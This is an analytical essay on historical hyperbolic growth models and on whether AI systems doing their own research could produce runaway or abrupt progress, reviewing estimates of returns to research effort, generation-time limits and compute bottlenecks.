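Yakovenko's predicted peak is doubtful. The world's population is already above it, at about 8.3 billion, though this alone isn't decisive because he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The bigger problem is that his curve falls about as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. That would mean losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years. A little over 60 million people die each year, or about two billion over 32 years. Deaths will increase as the population ages, but births would still have to almost stop. Yakovenko borrowed the formula from physics, and it doesn't account for how many children people have or how old they are. He accepts that the peak could come a decade or two later than predicted, but the slower decline that demographers expect is much more plausible.

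His more interesting claim is that the singularity was always impossible because human lives set a minimum timescale. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. The equation dN/dt = c·N² treats growth as continuous, so it allows ever shorter doublings. If growth happens in steps of fixed length, such as human generations, the same feedback still eventually outgrows any exponential, but the population stays finite at every step. A mathematical singularity therefore requires the feedback to speed up without limit.

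Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air and population rose together from 1700 to 2000. But fossil fuels can't explain the early growth well. By Kremer's figures, the world's population grew by about 290 million between 1700 and 1800. Roughly half of that growth was in China, which burned little coal, and new crops such as maize and sweet potatoes are a more likely cause there.

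In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) also arrives at about 1700, by assuming that humanity had to get through six very improbable steps to reach industrial growth. He compares what followed to the development of a cancer and calls it a terminal phase of human existence. The growth curve is also consistent with the view that humanity is a child and the acceleration is part of its growing up.

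### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster gave only a loose reason why population should speed up its own growth. Kremer supplied an economic one, with two parts.

The first part of Kremer's model links technology to population. Any number of people can use the idea of a plough, whereas a field can feed only so many. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, doubling the population doubles the number of inventions, and everyone can use them all. Kremer therefore assumes that technology, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, N: growth of A = g·N, where g measures how inventive each person is.

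The second part comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When people have more than they need to live on, more of their children survive, and population rises until income per head is back where it started. In Kremer's model, output is A·N^α, where A is technology and N is population. Land is fixed and α is less than 1, so each extra worker adds less than the last. If income per head, A·N^(α−1), always returns to the same level, technology must grow at (1 − α) times the rate of population. With α at two-thirds, technology that is 1% better eventually supports 3% more people.

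Together, the two parts give population N a percentage growth rate of [g/(1 − α)]·N. This rate is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he kept only 11 evenly spaced dates, the estimate roughly doubled to 1.11 points. So the direction of the relationship is much more certain than its size. For today's 8.3 billion people, the main estimate implies growth of about 4.3% a year, roughly five times the actual rate.

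He also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa). By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, the same order as their land areas and probably their initial populations. The theory predicts this order, but there are only a handful of cases, and the regions differed in other ways, such as which wild plants and animals people could domesticate.

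Other research supports the Malthusian part. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500. Those with better land or technology had denser populations, but they weren't noticeably richer.

The economist Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, used a model with a similar loop to study what produced modern growth. In his simulations, the most important factor was an increase in the share of output that went to inventors. If he is right, population growth alone would not have brought the Industrial Revolution when it came, since laws and institutions also had to reward invention.

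### How the loop broke, and how AI might close it

Kremer's model also explains why it breaks down. Technology can keep improving faster, but people can only have children so fast, and world population has never grown by much more than 2% a year for long. With α at two-thirds, population growth of 2% a year offsets technological growth of only about 0.67%. Any faster technological growth raises income per head. If technology grows by 1% and population by 2%, for example, income per head rises by a third of a percent each year.

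That starts a second change. Once incomes pass a certain level, people have fewer children, so population growth slows and more of each improvement goes into income. Income then rises faster, which lowers birth rates further. New ideas still create wealth, but greater wealth no longer increases population growth, or even reduces it. In Kremer's model, prosperity therefore slows population growth without a famine or an environmental collapse.

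Kremer considers a version of his model in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In that version, technology can grow at a steady rate in the long run only if the population keeps growing. If the population stops growing, the mechanism that produced thousands of years of acceleration would eventually lead to a gradual slowdown in technological progress, unless something other than people starts producing ideas.

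AI is the obvious candidate for causing a break. Scott Alexander argues in an essay, released as audio by the SSC Podcast (2019), that the world was on course for a singularity until about 1960, when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. If AI systems can do research, extra wealth can again produce extra researchers. A company with more money could run more AI systems, which would find more ideas and earn it more money. Alexander calls the argument very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

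This argument is a better reason to expect a break than the growth curve alone, because it identifies which part of the old feedback loop is missing and what might replace it. Building a data centre also takes far less time than raising a person to adulthood. But the historical record can't show that a loop relying on AI would produce runaway growth, because the extra inventors in the old loop were people, who could do every kind of work. For growth to run away, AI would have to do enough of the research by itself and improve faster than new ideas become harder to find.

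### One curve or a series of steps?

Population is a poor guide to modern growth because much of that growth is now in income per person. Economists who want a single series for all of history use world output, the value of everything people produce in a year. Two economists have drawn different forecasts from this series.

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into growth modes, in each of which output grows exponentially until a faster mode takes over. He estimates that output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. World output now doubles more slowly than every 6.3 years because, in his model, the economy is still a mixture of farming and industry. Output grew about 250 times as fast in the farming mode as in the hunting mode, and about 140 times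 as fast again in the industrial mode. If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, output will double every nine to sixteen days.

Hanson expected this mode to begin perhaps within a century. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each earlier mode before the next one began, and world output is now roughly a hundred times what it was in 1820. One or two more doublings would bring it into the same range, and at current growth rates they would take 25 to 50 years.

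Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode, and he was right to be cautious. The forecast rests on two transitions, and it changed a lot in a short time. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had put the doubling time of the next mode at anywhere from one month to four years, and an analysis two years later put it at about two weeks. These estimates differ too much to plan around.

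It is also hard to see how such a mode could last. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be about 67 million times as large after a year. If, like the earlier modes, this one ended after the economy had grown a few hundredfold, it would be over in about four months, and another mode, perhaps a hundred times faster, would begin. The modes would keep getting shorter, like the doublings in hyperbolic growth, so extending Hanson's steps indefinitely also produces a mathematical singularity.

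The economist David Roodman (2020) fitted a single model to the last twelve thousand years of economic output. In his model, the expected growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the square root of output, and random shocks push output above or below the expected path. He ran the model forward many times from the present, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

This approach has the advantage of including chance, so it can produce lucky and unlucky centuries, whereas fitting a smooth curve treats every departure as an error. Even so, growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution, and has been slower in recent decades, than Roodman's process makes likely. He read the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that people can use up, some paths collapsed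 instead of exploding.

The date of 2047 depends on a weakness in the model, which predicts next year's growth from the size of the economy without using its recent growth rate. For a hyperbolic curve, the time left before the singularity is 1/(b × growth rate). With b at about 0.5, a singularity 27 years after 2020 requires growth of about 7% a year in 2020. World output grows by about 3% a year, which gives about 67 years and moves the date to the 2080s. Even the later date assumes that growth will start to accelerate again, which it hasn't done for decades.

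Recent history fits Hanson's account better than Roodman's. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by a little over 3% a year since then, although output is now more than four times as large. If the growth rate rose with the square root of output, it would have doubled to about 10%. Hanson would expect steady growth within a mode. But he doesn't explain what would cause the next mode, whereas Roodman at least builds on a mechanism, the one Kremer described.

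### Are the ancient numbers good enough?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that we can't tell from the data which of the two accounts is right. Estimates of population and output before modern times are largely guesswork. Growth has clearly sped up since about 1500, but a single long transition, the Industrial Revolution, could explain that without any law linking growth to size.

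The early population figures are very uncertain. A US Census Bureau compilation of published estimates gives a world population of 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC and 5 to 20 million in 5000 BC, so the population could have halved or grown twentyfold between those dates. Even for the year 1, the fitted curve in *Doomsday* gives a population little more than half the estimate that Kremer used. An error of that size at one of the 24 data points would have pushed the typical error above 7%, so von Foerster and colleagues must have used lower estimates.

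Using several datasets doesn't help much, because they share sources. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces how other estimates drew on the same sources. The economist Angus Maddison, whose estimates are the standard source for historical output, also relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. The economist Brad DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes to estimate world output back to one million BC, and Hanson used DeLong's series.

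DeLong had no direct figures for income per head in most of this period. Between about 1850 and 1950, income per head and population growth rose together in a straight line, so he used that line to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. Much of the ancient output series is therefore derived from population data, and it provides little independent confirmation if it shows the same acceleration as the population series.

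Kremer had a partial answer to such worries. If a population estimate is too low by chance, growth afterwards will look too fast, so random errors make small populations seem to grow quickly. Kremer's theory predicts that larger populations grow faster, and he found that pattern despite these errors. In addition, McEvedy and Jones expected population to jump after major inventions and then level off, so any bias in their estimates should have hidden a smooth acceleration.

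But most of his evidence comes from the last few centuries. By his own figures, population grew by about 0.12% a year from 1000 BC to the year 1. Over the next thousand years the population was roughly twice as large, so growth should have roughly doubled, but it fell to about 0.04%. Garfinkel's objection holds up well here. Growth accelerated sharply after 1500, but there is not much reason to think that a single law governed the previous ten thousand years.

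Ron Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar data. He plots the reciprocal of population against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a falling straight line, and finds three such lines, from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200, and from AD 1400 to about 1950. Because the last line continues unbroken through the Industrial Revolution, he claims that industry had no effect on population growth and that no take-off occurred. In his view, the apparent spurt is just how a hyperbola looks on an ordinary graph.

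He is right that people often think they see a break in a curve that is accelerating smoothly. But "no take-off" is misleading, because by his own figures population growth rose from 0.16% a year in 1400 to 1.14% in 1950. He has shown at most that this acceleration needed no new cause around 1760.

Even that depends on the dataset. Yakovenko made the same kind of plot and found a sharp bend near 1700, where the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. For 1600, the two fitted curves give similar populations, about 510 million for Nielsen and 540 million for Yakovenko, but Nielsen's growth rate is almost three times Yakovenko's, at 0.23% a year against 0.085%. Small differences in estimated population can therefore produce large differences in the growth rate, which is where a take-off would show up.

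Nielsen also focuses on population, but the greatest change was in income per head. Kremer puts its growth at about 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% at the end. If the extra technology raised incomes instead of population, the population curve could stay smooth while the economy changed enormously.

Nielsen's first line, extended beyond 500 BC, reaches zero in about 103 BC. Someone in 500 BC with perfect population records could therefore have fitted 9,500 years of hyperbolic growth and predicted an infinite population within four centuries. Instead, growth slowed from 0.25% a year in 500 BC to 0.07% in AD 500. Nielsen doesn't draw this conclusion, but if his fit is right, a long hyperbolic trend had already failed once before von Foerster found another.

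### A century and a half at 2%

The best data cover a shorter period, and they show little acceleration. Income per head in the United States has grown by close to 2% a year since about 1870, a rate that multiplies income by about twenty in 150 years. The Great Depression cut it by more than a quarter, but by the 1950s it had returned close to its old trend.

Growth in the United States is especially informative because the country was at or near the technological frontier for most of this time. A poor country can grow by 8% a year for decades by adopting what others have invented, while growth at the frontier depends more on new ideas. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during these 150 years, and none of them moved the long-run rate far from 2%. Perhaps each was too small to matter on its own. Or perhaps growth would have fallen below 2% without a stream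 of such inventions, in which case a technology as important as electricity could arrive without any visible break.

Some evidence points to even weaker growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that productivity, which raises output without more labour or capital, grows by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by two points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. On their account, even long-range forecasts that assume steady exponential growth have been too optimistic.

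## Could AI that does research cause runaway progress?

Long-run growth stopped accelerating when richer people stopped having more children. AI systems that did research could restart the acceleration, because better systems would do more of the work that produces still better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

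Runaway progress doesn't necessarily follow, even if every machine can design a better one. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The machines keep improving but never get much more than 20% better than the first. Or suppose every successor is 10% better but takes twice as long to design as the last one. Then progress gets slower and slower. Whether progress runs away depends on how large the gains are and how long each one takes. Economists have mostly studied the size of the gains, and Ord studies the time.

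Most of the recent work concerns software alone. Better chips need factories that take years to build, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once. AI could also supply a very large research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so this output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

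### From research effort to runaway growth

The standard model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Let A be the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's needed to train an equally good system, A has tripled. Let E be research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and λ is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays fixed, the percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles.

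With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. Software that needs half the computing power lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c = k^λ. This is the general growth equation from earlier, with b = λ − β. It is also much like Kremer's population loop, with copies of software in place of children. If λ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the percentage growth rate falls over time.

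The returns ratio, λ/β, expresses the same condition. In the long run, each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of software quality. With a ratio of 1.4, doubling the AI workforce eventually improves the software enough to support 1.4 more doublings, which in turn support about two more. If the ratio is 0.7, each round adds less than the one before.

Papers on this subject use r for two different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for the returns ratio, λ/β, while Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether the model runs away. Away from that threshold, their values can differ a lot. If λ is 2.8 and β is 2, for example, the returns ratio is 1.4 but Ord's r is 1.8.

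### A singularity in seventeen months

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a returns ratio of about 1.39. Software quality, A, starts out growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, or 0.154 a month in continuous terms. As with von Foerster's equation, the solution is easiest to find by tracking a quantity that falls in a straight line, which here is 1/A^0.39 because λ − β is 0.39. If A starts at 1, this quantity starts at 1 and falls by 0.39 × 0.154, or 0.060, each month. It reaches zero after 16.65 months, when A becomes infinite.

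The 4.5-month doubling time describes only the starting pace. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes 3.94 months. If it instead took 4.5 months, the singularity would come after 19.0 months. Li and colleagues use these values for illustration and don't offer the dates as forecasts.

Chan and colleagues give a similar figure, but it measures something different. They calculate that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is 512 times as good as at the start and progress is more than ten times as fast. In their model, software then improves without limit within about seven more weeks, though they expect the model to break down before that point.

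The date is very sensitive to the returns ratio. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the starting pace at one doubling per 4.5 months.

| Returns ratio | Time until the model's singularity |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never |
| 1.05 | 10.7 years |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1.39 | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 7 months |

### Where the returns ratio comes from

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and are averages of estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and results by how fast software had reduced the computing power needed for a given performance. Their central estimates of the returns ratio run from about 1.2 to 1.9.

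The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, span the threshold, so they are consistent with either runaway progress or progress that slows down.

A count of papers is a poor measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. The measure of results is also weak, because it is one average growth rate for each field rather than a yearly record, and a single rate can't separate λ from β. The average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either value alone.

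That hope helps with whether progress runs away, which depends only on the ratio of λ to β. The date of the singularity also depends on the difference between them. If λ is really 1 and the ratio is still 1.39, β is 0.72, and the singularity in Li's example comes after 23 months instead of 17.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort directly at OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, based on the company's budget. By this measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold, so the returns ratio is roughly 0.96, just below the threshold.

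That result depends on how fast software was improving. Threefold a year means doubling every 7.6 months, whereas the worked example uses a newer estimate of 4.5 months, or more than sixfold a year. The OpenAI figures would give a ratio of about 1.6 at the faster rate, and Li's singularity would move out to 28 months at the slower one. Disagreement about the recent rate of progress is therefore enough to move the ratio across the threshold.

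Other errors could bias the ratio in either direction. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some software methods only help on very large systems. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may therefore count as software progress some gains that needed the extra hardware, which would make the ratio too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make it too low. The equation comes from the study of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in two years. So the estimates make a ratio above 1 a serious possibility, but they are too weak to establish it.

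### One date becomes many

The equation treats progress as smooth, but real progress arrives in separate improvements at irregular times. Li and colleagues built a version in which each improvement multiplies software quality by a fixed factor. The wait for the next improvement is random, but gets shorter on average as quality rises. As with the smooth equation, an explosion is certain if the returns ratio is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But this version gives a range of possible dates for the explosion instead of a single date, and the width of that range depends on how lumpy progress is.

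| Size of each improvement | Average date (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

The times taken by many small improvements average out, so their total is predictable. If progress depends on a few large breakthroughs, one long wait can delay everything, and a couple of lucky early breakthroughs can bring the date forward a lot. Li and colleagues have no measurement of the size of a typical improvement, so nobody knows which row is closest to reality.

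In this model, forecasts of the remaining time don't get proportionally more accurate as the event gets nearer. If each improvement doubles quality, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average. It is 7 months when the average wait is 19 months, and 0.7 months when the average wait is 1.9 months. After each improvement, the remaining process is the same as before except that every step is faster by the same factor, so the range of possible waits shrinks without changing shape.

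This makes preparation difficult. Suppose a government needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. In the same version of the model, it must begin while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double on average. The example starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late.

All of these ranges assume that the returns ratio is known, which it isn't. Li and colleagues also tried a spread of ratios that matches the interval of 0.73 to 2.09. With that spread, the chance of a runaway is about 74%. If one happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten years. The overall chance that a runaway takes over ten years or never comes is therefore about 31%. The long waits come from ratios barely above 1, and they are common enough to make the average wait infinite, even though a runaway is certain whenever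 the ratio exceeds 1. The percentages depend on the assumed spread, but very long waits are possible whenever the spread includes values just above 1.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter steps

In the standard model, super-exponential growth always leads to a mathematical singularity, because the equation raises A to a fixed power and any power above 1 produces both. Ord shows that in more general models of AI research, growth can be super-exponential without leading to a singularity.

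Suppose dA/dt = A·log(A). This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite at every date. More generally, for smooth growth with dA/dt = f(A), each small increase dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time taken to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). There is a singularity if and only if that integral is finite.

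Functions like A·log(A) fall in a narrow gap between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity, so on their own they might be a curiosity. Ord's more important point is that research improves AI in steps rather than continuously. People or AI systems must design, train, test and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. The time each cycle takes is called the generation time.

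If every trip takes at least some minimum time, however short, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount to capability. Bellina and colleagues' result about human generations follows the same logic. By Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips finish before some date, and capability grows without limit over those trips.

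The size of each gain matters surprisingly little to whether there is a singularity. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, which is an enormous gain. The total time in years, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the total time is about 100 years while the gains still add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

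In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how progress could run away. Suppose AIs that do research design faster computers and also run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), at which point speed would become infinite.

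If every doubling must take at least a month, because factories and tests need that long, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when the speed in Solomonoff's model becomes infinite, the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. There is no singularity, but people would still experience very rapid progress.

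The generation time seems almost certain to have a floor. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* answers that better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one. These are good reasons to expect the generation time to fall a long way, but a singularity requires it to fall towards zero. Some loops are already very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the system changes.

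Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding to the standard equation a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. Any delay prevents the singularity, whatever the returns ratio. But with a three-month delay and a ratio of 1.39, the logarithm of software quality still eventually doubles about every six months. Once software is a thousand times better than at the start, it is about a million times better six months later and a trillion times better six months after that.

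Ord's distinction also limits what people can conclude from data, because a singularity depends on the whole curve and a measurement over part of it can't confirm or rule one out. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and that pattern continued, it would grow about 310-fold in a year but stay finite at every date. Many people would still see a hyperbola in the first three months and work out when it would become infinite. A measurement of the returns ratio has the same limitation, since the ratio might be 1.4 today and 0.8 after a few more doublings.

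### Four phases and a ceiling

Ord thinks progress will probably go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, improvements run out and capability plateaus.

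Several things could determine how far progress goes before it levels off. There may be limits to what any mind can work out, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Limits on energy, or on what silicon chips or neural networks can do, could apply much earlier. Training data might also lack what an AI system needs to learn certain skills. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives conditions under which limits on power, cooling and memory alone rule out infinite growth.

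Even if progress eventually levels off, it could do so after software has become ten times as good or a billion times as good. Thorstad's objection that fast growth usually slows down is therefore correct but incomplete. How much software can improve before then is the important unknown, and none of these models measures it.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research involves training models to see what works, which takes computing power that better software can't create. The standard model leaves this out and treats AI researchers as the only input. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power and the supply of computers stays constant, adding researchers eventually stops increasing the number of experiments. Ho and Whitfill point out that there is then no explosion, however high the returns ratio.

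In a milder version, extra thinking makes up for some of the missing experiments. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and its supply is fixed, only the remaining third grows with AI labour. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide the returns ratio by three, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. By this calculation, progress speeds up after automation and then slows.

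Whether AI research could cause runaway progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the formula F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where F is research effort, K is computing power and L is labour, each starting at 1. When ρ (rho) is 1, either input can fully replace the other, but when ρ is negative, both are essential. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the L term shrinks to zero and F can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −1 the ceiling is 2, so even infinitely many researchers would only double the pace. With ρ at −0.2 the ceiling is 32, close to the 30-fold speed-up in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, and with ρ at −0.1 it is 1,024.

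*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. It used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and two models gave opposite answers. In the basic model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so an explosion is possible. The other model assumes that useful experiments must be about as large as the best current systems, so they need more computing power as those systems grow. In that model, labour and computing power are complements, and the limited supply of computing power prevents an explosion.

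One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. This works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on ever larger systems, the bigger experiments will use up the computing power saved. A better reply is that researchers already predict how large systems will behave from much smaller ones, and AI might learn to do this more accurately. Computing power per researcher has also changed enormously over the field's history without either computing power or research labour becoming a hard limit, which is some evidence that ρ isn't far below zero. But that history mostly concerns computing power in general, not experiments at the largest scale, where the problem would arise.

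Holding computing power constant also removes one source of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, if the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast just to keep AI improving at the same rate. Companies are still adding chips, so software probably doesn't need to speed up that much.

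### Data and tasks that AI can't do

Language models learned from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Companies have partly solved this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and a computer can check the answers. This method suits AI research well because AI systems can test many changes quickly, but it suits biology much less because experiments on living things are slow and expensive. Runaway progress could therefore produce systems that are far better at programming but only a little better at medicine. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the whole economy and finds that scarce data make automation slow in the long run, yet growth still becomes explosive once capital can accumulate.

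The loop could also stall on a task that research needs and AI can't do. If people have to spend an hour checking each result, a million AI researchers will mostly produce results that wait to be checked. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology separately. Each unit of computing power does more research, and the share of tasks that only humans can do gets smaller. Cheaper AI labour does little for a task that AI can't do at all, so the second effect determines whether the human tasks hold up research.

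The standard model includes only the first effect, because it treats better software as more workers. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely keep to a subject, would achieve very little. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. The model could therefore predict too little progress, since one brilliant researcher may find what a million ordinary ones would miss, or too much, since capability may have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

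Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine these limits in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by adding shortages of human labour, data and several kinds of computing power to a model of the loop. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

People could also weaken the loop on purpose. Li and colleagues calculate the effect of a company moving part of its AI workforce from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only postpones the singularity. If half the workers moved, it would arrive after about 44 months instead of 17. But the runaway would become ordinary exponential growth if the share rose as AI improved, to 47% when software is ten times as good and 85% when it is a thousand times as good. So even if the technology allows an explosion, whether one happens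 depends partly on what companies and governments choose.

### Abrupt without a singularity

The transition claim requires a change that takes years or a few decades, but it doesn't require anything to become infinite. Ord's theorem therefore removes the final date from the argument but leaves the abruptness mostly intact. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. For example, if AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth.

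Even a returns ratio below 1 allows a large jump. Suppose automation multiplies research effort a hundredfold, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, so the ratio is about 0.71. Progress at first becomes ten times as fast, then slows as ideas get harder to find. If software was doubling every 4.5 months before, it improves 100,000-fold in about two and a half years, when the pace returns to its original level. At the old pace, the same improvement would have taken more than six years. This calculation ignores the limits on experiments, which could shrink the jump considerably, but it shows that progress can be fast for a while even when the ratio is below the threshold of 1 that growth needs to sustain itself.

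The case for an abrupt change in AI software is much stronger than the case for a singularity, because an abrupt change doesn't require the generation time to vanish or the returns ratio to stay above 1 forever. It does require AI to do nearly all of the research, and experiments must use little enough compute, or be predictable enough, for the extra labour to be useful.

The idea that the change happens only once has less support. A plateau set by the laws of physics would be final, but one set by the limits of today's chips or neural networks would last only until somebody found something better. That discovery could start another burst of growth, and there is no obvious reason it would be the last.

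## Do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show a break?

If AI research had begun to speed itself up, AI progress would either jump or settle into a faster pace. Recognising a jump requires knowing what the earlier trend predicted. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose the best machine five years ago scored 600 units, scores had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine scores 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

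### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the size of ships to the temperatures at which materials superconduct, and found 88 discontinuities, meaning jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Most came from records too patchy to show what the trend had been. Only ten events clearly put a well-established trend a century or more ahead, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps should be less common in technologies generally.

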